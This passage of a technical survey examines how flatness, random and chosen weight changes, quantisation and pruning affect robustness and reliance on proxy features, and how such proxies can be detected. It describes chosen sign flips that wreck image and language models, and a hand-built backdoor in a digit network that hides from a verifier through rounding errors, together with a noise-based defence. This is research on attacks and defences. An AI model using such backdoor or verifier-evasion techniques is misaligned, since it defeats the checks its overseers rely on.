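Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, extend the single-example calculation to non-linear networks. They prove that for each example, any small weight change has the same effect on the output as some input change, and vice versa. The size of the matching change depends on how strongly the output responds to weights and to inputs. If the strongest response to the weights is ten times the weakest response to the input, a weight change of length 0.1 may need an input change of length up to 1 to match it. If some part of the output hardly responds to the input, the upper limit on the input change becomes too large to be informative.

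The matching change can be different for each example. Yoo and Yoon infer that stability to input changes brings stability to weight changes, and vice versa. The first inference is sound because no shared weight change can do harm if every example tolerates all input changes up to the matching size. The second holds only if every example tolerates every weight change in the region, and a low average loss doesn't guarantee that. The averaging classifier keeps its average accuracy under any shared weight change of 8%, but loses almost all of it under input changes of 8%.

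*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, by Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), argues that training against weight changes also protects against input changes. A layer that computes Wx produces Wx + Wδ if its input changes by δ, and Wx + δx if its weights change by δ. Later layers that are robust to one kind of disturbance should therefore be robust to the other.

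Their analysis uses many weak features and one sturdy one, as in the 10,000-feature example. Both sharpness-aware training and adversarial training increase the classifier's relative reliance on the sturdy feature. With a signal of η in each weak feature, training against input changes of size ε multiplies this reliance by η/(η − ε), and training against weight changes of size ε multiplies it by about 1 + ⅔ε². If η is 0.04, a 10% increase requires an input change of about 0.004 or a weight change of about 0.39. Weights and inputs have different scales, so the ratio between these numbers means little, but training against small weight changes has a weak effect because the increase is proportional to ε².

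Their experiments fit this, and show that sharpness-aware training and adversarial training are related but far from interchangeable. In one comparison, accuracy under attack was 3.4% after ordinary training, 25.4% after sharpness-aware training and 52% to 58% after adversarial training. Sharpness-aware training slightly raised accuracy on normal pictures, from 76.0% to 78.7%, whereas adversarial training lowered it to between 58% and 64%.

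### Flatness depends on how the weights are written

Researchers often summarise sensitivity to weights as flatness. At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero, so the effect of a small weight change Δ depends on the curvature:

increase in loss ≈ ½ Δᵀ H Δ.

Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most, and its trace is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. A minimum is flat if these numbers are small and sharp if they are large.

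*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that these numbers change under the layer rescaling described earlier, even though the outputs stay the same. This can be seen in a network with one neuron and two positive weights, a and b, whose output is b × max(0, a × x). Its training set is a single example with x = 1 and a target of 1, and its loss is half the squared error. The loss is zero whenever a × b = 1, and the largest eigenvalue there is a² + b².

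| Weights | Largest eigenvalue | Loss after adding 0.1 to b |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 2 | 0.005 |
| a = 10, b = 0.1 | 100.01 | 0.5 |

The two networks are equally robust to input changes, but the second looks fifty times sharper. For networks of this type with one hidden layer, Dinh and colleagues proved that this rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large at any minimum where the curvature is not zero. They also proved that the region around every minimum where the loss stays low has infinite volume, so measuring flatness by that volume doesn't help.

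A common remedy is to multiply the curvature by the squared size of the weights. In the example, the curvature for b alone is a², so the product is a² × b², which is 1 for both networks. Such measures compare relative changes, and rescaling the layers does not affect them.

Networks that are less sensitive to changes in their weights are sometimes also less sensitive to changes in their inputs. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) compares two networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in colliders. The network with the smaller leading eigenvalue was also more robust to random errors in the particles' momentum. However, random errors are a much easier test than errors chosen to fool the network.

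### A robustness certificate that failed

A robustness certificate is a proof that no input change below a certain size can raise the loss by more than a set amount. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, tried to derive one from flatness. They treat the network as a feature extractor followed by a last layer with weights w. An input change alters the features, but a suitable change to w, with the original features, would produce the same scores. The slope and curvature of the loss with respect to w therefore determine how much the input change raises the loss.

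At a minimum the slope is zero, so they dropped it and kept the curvature. For an input change of size δ, their bound on the increase in loss is

δ² L² κ / (2r²) + a smaller term in δ³,

where κ is the relative sharpness of the last layer (its curvature times the squared size of its weights), L limits how much the feature extractor can stretch a change, and r is the smallest length of the features. A flatter network would then be safe against larger input changes.

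*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) refuted the certificate with a dataset of three points. All three have the input x = 1, but two have label 1 and one has label 0. Weights of 0 for label 0 and log 2 for label 1 give label 1 a probability of 2/3, which is the best a classifier can do.

At this minimum, the two examples with label 1 each pull the probability up, and the third pulls it down twice as hard. The slopes average to zero, but each one is nonzero. If an attacker changes one example, the change in its loss depends on that example's slope, not the average. Moving the input of a label-1 example from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.00232, more than 210 times the certificate's claimed maximum of 0.000011.

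The certified radius is wrong too. If the loss may rise by at most 0.0001, the certificate counts all input changes up to 0.0299 as safe. The change of 0.01 is well within this radius but raises the loss by 23 times the permitted amount.

The mistake is to treat a property of the average over examples as a property of each example. The bound would hold at a minimum of a single example's loss, but the usual classification loss has no such minimum at finite weights, because greater confidence in the right answer always lowers the loss.

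Opazo repaired the bound by restoring the slope. If the features change by a vector d, the loss rises by at most

‖d‖ × ‖g‖ + (D²/8) × ‖d‖²,

where g is the slope of that example's loss with respect to its features, and D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. In the three-point example, this gives a limit of 0.002317 for an actual increase of 0.002316. Nearly all of it comes from the slope.

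The missing slope term also matters in trained networks. Opazo changed the last-layer features of 2,048 test pictures in each of five networks trained on CIFAR-10. For changes up to 0.3% of the features' length, the loss always rose by more than the curvature term alone. At 0.1%, the slope term was typically about ten times as large as the curvature term. The repaired bound held in every test but was loose for larger changes. At 1%, it was typically 38 times the actual increase. The bound covers changes to the features, so a guarantee about pictures still requires a limit on how much the earlier layers can amplify an input change.

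Opazo found a further problem with the sharpness measure in the certificate. Rescaling layers does not affect the measure, but adding the same vector to the weights of every class does. This shift changes all the scores for an input by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. But it also changes the size of the weights, which can make the measure arbitrarily large. A standard convention in statistics uses such a shift to set one class's weights to zero. This doubles the measure on average compared with weights that average to zero across classes. Subtracting the average class vector from every class's weights before computing the measure solves the problem.

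### Flat regions where the network is wrong

Some experiments by Walter and colleagues that do not depend on the certificate show why flatness is a poor guide to robustness. For the usual classification loss, the relative sharpness of an example has as a factor the sum of p(1 − p) over the classes, where p is the probability the network gives to each class. With two classes, this sum is 0.5 when the network is undecided and about 0.02 when it is 99% confident. Confidence alone therefore makes the loss look about 25 times flatter, even if the network is wrong.

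Walter and colleagues tracked this measure during attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. It rose as the image approached the point where the network's answer flips, then fell almost to zero once the network had become confident in the wrong answer. They call this low region the "Uncanny Valley".

They also multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50 without retraining. Larger factors made the network more confident and so flatter by their measure. With a factor of 50, the loss stayed almost constant for much of an attack and then rose sharply. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which one is highest, so the flattened networks gave the same answers to the same attacked pictures, and only the loss changed.

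### Sharper but more reliable networks

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, often found that methods that make networks more reliable also make them sharper, which suggests that flatness is not a dependable sign of robustness. They trained three types of image network on three image datasets, using ten random starts for each setting. From each start, they trained a plain network and others with a penalty on large weights, altered copies of the images, sharpness-aware training or certain combinations of these.

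The networks trained with these methods often ended up at sharper minima than networks trained without them. They also tended to be more accurate on new images and on images with blur, noise or compression, to have better-calibrated confidence, and to agree more with one another across random starts. Two of the sharpness measures are unaffected by rescaling the layers, so the result isn't just a product of how the weights are scaled. The pattern varied with the training method, and in some settings the flatter networks did better.

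This seems to conflict with another theorem by Yoo and Yoon, which links training on altered copies to flatter minima. Both results can be true, because the theorem compares the sharpest solutions that fit the ordinary data perfectly with the sharpest that fit the altered data perfectly, and real training may find other solutions.

A small experiment by Mason-Williams and colleagues suggests how an accurate network can have a sharp minimum. They trained networks to separate points on an inner circle from points on an outer one, then moved the circles closer together. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but the closer the circles were, the sharper the minimum. A boundary in a narrow gap leaves less room for changes to either the weights or the inputs. The two kinds of sensitivity therefore rose together here because of the data, not because of a proxy.

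## What weight changes do to trained networks

Like the pixel-total rule, trained networks can keep working after large random changes to their weights but fail after a small, well-chosen one. The effects of rounding and pruning are harder to interpret, because both can remove some features and leave others intact.

### Random and chosen sign flips

Computers use one bit to store a weight's sign, so flipping that bit turns 0.3 into −0.3. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) compared random sign flips with chosen ones in 48 image networks trained on ImageNet. In many of them, even 100,000 random flips did not consistently lower accuracy, because random errors mostly cancel. For a network with 25 million weights, that many flips reverse 0.4% of the weights and typically change the weight vector by about 13% of its length.

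Two chosen flips cut ResNet-50's accuracy by 99.8% relative to its original level, leaving it below 0.2%. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives 0.1%. After ten chosen flips, 43 of the 48 networks had lost more than 60% of their accuracy. Larger networks were not clearly more resistant.

Language models showed a similar contrast between chosen and random flips. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model, solved 78% of 50 mathematics problems before any flips. After two chosen flips it solved none and kept repeating the same sentence, but after 27 random flips it still solved 70%. Two other reasoning models went from 86% to 80% and from 94% to 92% after 100 random flips.

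The Qwen3 model contains many subnetworks called experts and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. The two flips were in different experts, so a lot of the text never passed through either one. Galil and colleagues think the damage spread because the model computes each new word partly from its activations for earlier words, some of which were corrupted.

Proxies do not explain these collapses. In the image networks, the damaged weights included early edge detectors. A simplified edge detector subtracts the brightness just below a point from the brightness just above it, which gives zero wherever the picture is uniform. If one sign flips, it adds the two values instead and responds strongly to every bright area. Later layers use edges to recognise both animals and backgrounds, so the damage affects core features as well as proxies. If a background proxy had survived in ResNet-50,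 the network would still have classified many ordinary test pictures correctly.

Sometimes the damage was only partial. After one flip, a network that outlines and names objects still outlined a dog accurately but mislabeled it. Galil and colleagues had changed only the part of the network that extracts features, not the parts that draw outlines and assign names.

### Noise and fine-tuning after long pretraining

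Developers first pretrain a language model on a large body of general text, then fine-tune it for particular uses. More pretraining generally makes a model better, but Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that it can also make the model easier to damage.

One experiment compared two published versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model, from different stages of pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version was worse, by up to 3% on a test of following instructions and by about 2% on a set of science questions. It performed about as well as a version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The effect did not appear in a model with 7 billion weights, at least up to 3 trillion tokens.

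To study the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to their weights. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model treats as plausible at each step, so lower is better. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models pretrained for longer. With enough noise, the perplexity of the altered models first fell as pretraining went on, then rose because the growing sensitivity to noise outweighed the gains from more pretraining. Fine-tuning with a fixed step size had a similar effect.

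They also proved that this happens in a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But random noise in the weights raises the loss by 2dγ²σ for each feature the network has learned, where d is the number of inputs and γ is the standard deviation of the noise.

With 100 inputs and noise of 0.05, this cost is 0.5σ. The table shows how learning one more feature then affects the loss.

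| Strength of feature | Loss removed by learning it | Loss added by noise | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 lower |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | None |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.06 higher |

Beyond a strength of 0.5, each additional feature worsens the noisy network, even though it improves the noiseless one. All of these features are real parts of the task, so the theory explains growing sensitivity without proxy features.

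The number of tokens may not be the main cause. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and developers usually lower it during pretraining, so OLMo-1B's later versions also came from a stage with smaller steps. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) studied SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, whose developers kept the rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it towards the end. Both models' sensitivity to random weight noise stayed level while the rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate fell. In SmolLM3-3B, the damage from fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

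Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The lower learning rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Springer and colleagues' small models all ended pretraining with a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. But the longer runs also included more steps at low learning rates, so the effects of learning rate and training length are hard to separate.

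If sharpness causes the problem, flatter models should survive weight changes better. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. When they pretrained a small model on 24 billion tokens, rounding its weights to 4 bits raised its loss by 0.14 after ordinary training and by 0.08 after sharpness-aware training. They then trained a model with a billion weights, using the sharpness-aware method only for the last 50 billion tokens. This model lost 40% less of its benchmark score under 4-bit rounding than an ordinarily trained one, and 31% less after fine-tuning on mathematics problems. The method showed no such benefit after fine-tuning on music data.

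Flatness directly measures how weight changes affect the loss, so it works better here than it did for input attacks, which it predicted poorly. Watts and colleagues found that sharpness-aware training reduced the curvature along the direction fine-tuning moved the weights. The usual curvature formula mostly overestimated the damage, especially when fine-tuning took large steps.

These experiments show that long pretraining makes what a model has learned easier to disturb. They measured average loss and benchmark scores, so they don't show whether the model's proxy features degrade more than its core features.

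### Rounding and the pull of the background

In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) measured this for quantisation. They applied 16 quantisation methods to ten vision-language models, which match pictures to text descriptions, and ran more than 700,000 evaluations. To look for proxies, they used CounterAnimal, a collection of photographs of animals in usual and unusual surroundings.

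Their measure, the relative spurious gap, is

(accuracy in usual surroundings − accuracy in unusual surroundings) / accuracy in usual surroundings.

A model that is right 80% of the time in usual surroundings and 60% in unusual ones has a gap of 20/80, or 25%. The table shows how many percentage points this gap changed by after quantisation. Activations had 8 bits throughout.

| Method | 8-bit weights | 6-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
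|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rounding after training | +2.6 | +2.8 | +12.5 |
| Further training with rounding switched on | +1.6 | +2.1 | +9.1 |
| Rotation and learned step size | −0.1 | +0.2 | +4.0 |

Elsewhere in the paper, the figure for simple 8-bit rounding is 2.7. The method in the last row avoided most of the increase, and its changes at 8 and 6 bits were too small to distinguish from zero. Ordinary rounding spaces its levels to cover the largest values, so a few extreme activations make the steps coarse for all the others. Rotating the activations before rounding spreads the extreme values over many dimensions, which allows smaller steps. Further training then adjusts the step size.

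Bouguerra and colleagues attribute the wider gap to rounding, which removes fine distinctions and leaves coarse cues. They split the activations just before the output into components, ordered by how much each one varies between pictures. Rounding adds noise of roughly the same size to every component. Noise of 0.1 hardly affects a component that typically varies by 5, but it obscures one that varies by 0.05. In one CLIP model, classification using only the eight most variable components improved after quantisation, while classification using the components beyond the 64th got worse.

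If an animal's surroundings produce strong components and its identifying details produce weak ones, rounding will make the model rely more on the surroundings. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks favour features that are large or amplified in the input, but Bouguerra and colleagues did not check separately which components carry the background. Rounding could have the opposite effect on some proxies. Traces of image compression, for example, are faint in the picture, and if they are also faint in the activations, rounding should remove them before it affects the details that identify the animal.

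The gap can also widen without any change in what the model relies on. Suppose quantisation lowers the accuracy of the model in the example above by 10 points in both kinds of surroundings, to 70% and 50%. The gap then rises from 25% to 28.6%. The small increases at 8 and 6 bits could therefore come from a general loss of accuracy. This is a less likely explanation for the rise of 12.5 points, which would require both accuracies in this example to fall by about 27 points. A more direct test would check whether the model's new wrong answers tend to be animals that usually live in the surroundings shown.

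Quantisation also improved the models in some ways. In nearly 40% of 20,160 evaluations at 8 bits, the models became better calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. In 8.5% of the evaluations, accuracy improved too. The models coped better with artificial noise and blur, by 8.9% on average, but slightly worse with natural changes such as drawings in place of photographs. These results fit the idea that rounding removes fine detail, which can be either useful or distracting.

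### Pruning and stereotypes

Pruning can have a similar effect in language models. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) tested three models, pruned by up to 70%, on 12,148 questions about short passages. A passage might mention two people of different ages without making clear which one did something. The model could choose the person who fits a stereotype, the other person, or "unknown", which is always the right answer. Random guessing would give the stereotyped answer a third of the time.

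In these questions, the core feature is what the passage says. The stereotype is a plausible proxy because it may well have helped the model predict text during pretraining.

The table shows the results for Wanda, a common pruning method that keeps the weights that matter most on a sample of ordinary text.

| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity | Stereotyped answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 4.37 | 28.2% |
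| Mistral-7B | 50% | 4.52 | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 70% | 7.12 | 40.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 8.94 | 6.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50% | 13.10 | 6.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 67.71 | 33.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | None | 4.44 | 14.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 50% | 5.66 | 14.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 70% | 19.40 | 38.1% |

Mistral-7B at 50% is the most striking case. Its perplexity rose by only 3.5%, which most developers would accept, but its share of stereotyped answers rose by 83.7%, to well above a third. The increase appeared in all five categories of question, including age, religion and race. Guessing cannot explain it, because a model that guesses would choose the stereotyped answer a third of the time. Mistral-7B did so when Rath and Maliakkal instead removed half of its weights at random, which raised its perplexity to almost 100,000.

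They call this a paradox, since the method that best preserves fluent language also produces the most bias. But the pattern appeared at 50% in only one of the three models. In the other two, perplexity rose noticeably and the share of stereotyped answers hardly changed.

Their other main result, at 70%, is harder to interpret. Among questions on which the original model had never given a stereotyped answer in five runs, 47% to 59% now received at least one. They describe this as new bias, but guessing could produce much of it. A model that guessed afresh in every run would give at least one stereotyped answer to 87% of the questions, and one that guessed once and then repeated its answer would do so for 33%. Gemma-2-9B at 70% chose the stereotyped person 33.2% of the time, "unknown" 33.7% and the other person 33.1%, so on average its answers look just like guesses. The other two models still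 leaned slightly towards the stereotype.

Rath and Maliakkal suggest that fine-tuning taught the models to withhold judgement through a fairly small set of weights, which Wanda removes because they are not very active on ordinary text. That would explain the result for Mistral-7B, but they did not test whether those weights exist. Their largest model had 9 billion weights, and larger ones may have more spare capacity.

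### Features lost while scores hold

Perplexity can hide other kinds of damage too. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to list thousands of features in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. Duan ran the same text through the original and rounded models and measured the correlation between each feature's activations in the two. A feature counted as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9 and as damaged if it was below 0.5.

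| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Features surviving | Features damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved even though 18.7% of the features no longer met the threshold. At 6 bits, nearly half fell short, but none had dropped below 0.5, so rounding had degraded these features without destroying them. The improvement in perplexity may not mean much, because the original model's perplexity was high for a model of this kind, at 459 in this test and 46 in a better one. The 6-bit model also improved in the better test.

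Features with weak signals were most at risk. When Duan sorted the features by their highest activation, only 5% of the weakest quarter survived at 6 bits, compared with 92% of the strongest quarter. Rarely active features were no more fragile than others after accounting for strength. Pruning the smallest weights damaged largely the same features when perplexity was about the same, and the features' damage scores under the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.98.

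Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, found larger differences between the two methods. They compared rounding weights to 4 bits with pruning half of them, in two models that answer questions about pictures. After pruning, the models relied on mostly the same components as before, but many features pointed in new directions or were weaker. After rounding, the models had more new features and used their less important components differently, but the features they kept were better aligned with the originals than after pruning. Accuracy fell modestly. On one test of reading text in pictures, LLaVA scored 47.9% before compression, 45.6% after rounding and 42.0% after pruning. Pruning also made models much less likely to refuse harmful requests.

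These results may not conflict. Duan pruned only about 16% of the weights and checked an existing list of features, while Elluru and colleagues made larger changes and learned a new list covering both versions of each model. The new list had thousands of features but came from only a few hundred sets of pictures, so its details are less certain.

Neither study sorted features into proxies and core features. But Duan's result suggests that a feature's strength matters more to how well it survives weight changes than whether it is a proxy or a core feature. If so, weight changes should damage weak features of either kind before strong ones.

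### A hidden behaviour that slight noise removes

A weight change can also switch off an unwanted behaviour and leave everything else intact. The clearest example is a network that Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built to test verifiers in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*. Verifiers are programs that try to prove that no input change up to a certain size will alter a network's answer.

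Researchers added a hidden behaviour to a network that reads handwritten digits. If one corner pixel became slightly brighter, the network gave the next digit instead of the right one. The behaviour depended on a calculation whose result was decided by rounding errors. Computers store only a limited number of digits for each number, so adding a small number to a huge one can lose the small one, and the result can depend on the order of the additions. A verifier, which checks whether small changes to a picture can fool the network, did the sums differently from the network and missed the behaviour. It reported that such changes could fool the network on 4.38% of test pictures, when the true figure was 100%.

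As a defence, Zombori and colleagues added random noise to each weight, at most one billionth of its size. Accuracy on normal pictures stayed at 98.1%. About half the time, the noise switched the hidden behaviour off permanently. Otherwise the behaviour remained, but the verifier could now detect it. In one such network, it did so for 98.3% of the test pictures.

The behaviour was this fragile because it relied on two huge quantities cancelling exactly, a much more extreme version of the score 50u − 49v. Under larger noise, which changed each weight by up to 1%, the original network kept its accuracy of 98.1%, while the network with the hidden behaviour fell to 37.4%.

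The corner pixel is not strictly a proxy, since it is black in every ordinary picture and so predicts nothing. The researchers also designed the calculation by hand. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce such a delicately balanced one, so slight noise is unlikely to remove the proxies that networks learn during training.

### Three possible outcomes

A weight change can break the proxy, break the core feature so that the proxy takes over, or break everything. Average accuracy and perplexity often fail to tell these outcomes apart, but separate accuracies for examples where proxy and label agree and where they disagree usually can. For a network that uses both kinds of feature, the expected changes are:

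| Outcome | Accuracy where proxy and label agree | Accuracy where they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy breaks | Stays the same or falls | Rises |
| The core feature breaks and the proxy takes over | Stays high | Falls |
| Everything breaks | Moves to about chance | Moves to about chance |

The chosen sign flips in ResNet-50 broke the whole network, as did random pruning of half the weights in Mistral-7B. The best candidates for cases where a proxy took over are Mistral-7B after Wanda pruning at 50% and the vision-language models with 4-bit weights. Only Bouguerra and colleagues compared the two groups of examples directly, and their measure doesn't separate a shift towards the proxy from a general loss of accuracy. None of these experiments showed a weight change breaking a proxy that a network had learned in ordinary training. The hidden behaviour in the digit network comes closest,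 but it was neither learned nor a proxy.

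## Detecting proxies from data and behaviour

Comparing accuracy between groups of examples helps only once someone has named the proxy. Several methods can find or confirm a proxy without explaining how the network works internally. Some need only the dataset, some change an input and record the network's output, and some score how much each part of an input contributed to the output.

### Training on part of the input

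In natural language inference, a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to predict the label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) describes a simple classifier that was given only the hypotheses and still did much better than always choosing the most common label. Crowd workers had written the hypotheses to fit given labels, and their word choices correlated with those labels.

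In a partial-input test, researchers remove part of every training and test example, train a new model on the rest and compare its accuracy with guessing. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) reports that on SNLI, a large collection of paired premises and hypotheses, accuracy was 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 88.3% from both sentences.

One way to check image data for proxies is to train a network on only a small patch of background. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) cites a dataset in which networks trained on seemingly blank patches of 20 by 20 pixels reached 87.8% accuracy, compared with 3.6% for random guessing. This comparison is fair only if the classes are equally common, because otherwise a network can beat guessing by always naming the largest class. *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns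 in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) reports up to 75.6% accuracy from background patches of breast images, where guessing gives 50%. It also reports above-chance accuracy on a balanced version of the data, which is better evidence than the 75.6%.

High accuracy shows that a cue exists but not that models use it, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out. A network that sees the whole picture may ignore the background. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) comes closer to testing use, because it trained networks on whole pictures of crops and weeds, then tested them on patches. Accuracy stayed above chance on six of the eight datasets, and on one dataset it fell only from 92.2% to 91.1%. But one of the five patches came from the centre of the picture and may have included part of the plant.

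Low accuracy can also mislead, because a dataset can pass the hypothesis-only test and still contain proxies. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a new set of sentence pairs about Southeast Asian cultures, passes: models given only the hypothesis scored 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. Feng and colleagues show how a dataset with a proxy can pass too. They added one code word to each premise and one to each hypothesis. When the premise contains word A, the label is "implies" if the hypothesis contains B, "contradicts" if it contains F and "leaves open" if it contains D. Other premise words pair with B, D and F differently, so that each word appears equally often with every label. As with XOR, a model can predict the label from the two words together but not from either one alone.

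Real data contain milder versions. When Feng and colleagues also gave the hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose to 74.6%, and it solved 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. A premise that ends in "camera", for example, tends to describe someone smiling, so a hypothesis about a crying boy is probably a contradiction.

Researchers have since applied the test to models that answer questions about pictures and videos. A model can answer correctly without using the picture or video because it already knows the answer or because the benchmark's answers are predictable. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, separate these two causes. They split a benchmark's questions into five parts, train a text-only language model on the questions and answers of four parts, and score it on the fifth, repeating this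 until they have scored every part. They then compare the result with the same model's score before training.

| Test | Text-only score before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |

The gains on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench come from patterns in the questions and answers. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2", and in CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object 60 times out of 64. The model learned almost nothing on MMMU, yet GPT-4o answers 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the pictures, so it probably relies on prior knowledge there.

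Brown and colleagues also show that a model with access to the videos can benefit from such patterns. They fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 new questions written with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it.

### Screening with a weak network

A partial-input test requires someone to guess which part of the input contains the cue. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues avoid this guess in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) by limiting the network instead of the input. They assume that hard problems rarely have easy solutions, so if a weak network does almost as well as a strong one, both may be relying on a proxy.

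They tried this on handwritten digits whose colour depended on the digit, using a linear classifier as the weak network and a 56-layer image network as the strong one. Their accuracies on coloured test digits differed by only 2.9 percentage points. The strong network scored 99.9% on these digits but 38.4% on uncoloured ones, so it relied heavily on colour. But the small gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because linear classifiers reach roughly 92% on ordinary handwritten digits without colour. A test on small photographs with an added texture cue is more convincing. The weak network scored 70.1% and the strong one 88.0%, and these scores fell to 8.5% and 41.4% on photographs without the cue.

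A weak network can also identify individual examples that contain a proxy. Dagaev and colleagues took pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and marked 30% of the training pictures, either with a line of three coloured pixels in a corner or with a faint noise pattern over the whole picture. The weak network tended to be more confident in the correct label when a picture was marked. Its confidence separated marked from unmarked pictures with 91.5% accuracy for the line and 90.4% for the noise. The strong network's confidence gave 70.0% accuracy, no better than calling every picture unmarked.

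The result for noise is especially useful because people can hardly see the pattern. But the method produces only a list of suspiciously easy examples, and someone has to work out what they have in common. It can also flag examples that are easy for good reasons, and it misses proxies that the weak network cannot learn. For example, a linear classifier would miss Feng and colleagues' code words.

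### Changing only the proxy

The most direct way to test a suspected proxy is to change it and nothing else. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) turn this test into a score in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They add the proxy to inputs that lack it and that the network does not assign to the proxy's class, then measure the fraction that moves to that class. They treat a network as relying on the proxy if the score is above 0.85 and as not relying on it if the score is below 0.1.

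The edit must not change anything else that matters, which is easy to ensure when pasting a hospital tag into the corner of an X-ray but harder when painting in a sign of disease. The result also applies only to proxies as strong as the one the researchers added.

Comparing a model's accuracy across groups of examples can help detect a proxy without editing the inputs. Dagaev and colleagues used three test sets, in which the proxy pointed to the right class, pointed to the wrong class or was absent. With natural data, researchers have to find such groups. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, trained a COVID-19 classifier on X-rays from two collections and got 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the classes. The classifier was correct on every image from one collection, but its accuracy on the other was only 75.2%, and it misclassified 40%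 of the uninfected patients there as having COVID-19. Such a gap suggests a proxy but doesn't identify it, and the second collection was also more varied, which could have made its images harder to classify.

### Scoring each pixel

An attribution method scores how much each part of an input contributes to one of a network's possible answers. For pictures, the scores form a map that people can check for highlighted areas unrelated to the task. Most methods need access to the network's gradients, but not an understanding of its parts.

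One widely used method, integrated gradients, compares the picture x with a baseline b, often a black picture. If S is the network's score for the chosen class, the attribution of pixel i is

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes gradually from the baseline to the full picture. The integral averages how strongly the class score responds to pixel i along the way, and the factor in front multiplies this average by the pixel's total change. The attributions of all pixels add up to S(x) − S(b), so the method divides the whole change in score among the pixels.

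Looking through thousands of maps one at a time is slow, and a person can miss a cue that appears in only some of them. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, therefore grouped the maps by computer. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) Their procedure has four steps:

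1. Compute a map for every picture of a class. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it at each neuron in proportion to what each input contributed.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps with a clustering algorithm.
4. Look for well-separated groups and show these to a person.

For horse pictures in a standard photograph collection, the procedure found four groups. In one, the classifier responded to the horse and rider, and in another to hurdles and other riding equipment. In the remaining two, it responded to a photographer's tag that appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The classifier was an older type, not a neural network, and a deep network trained on the same pictures did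 not depend on the tag.

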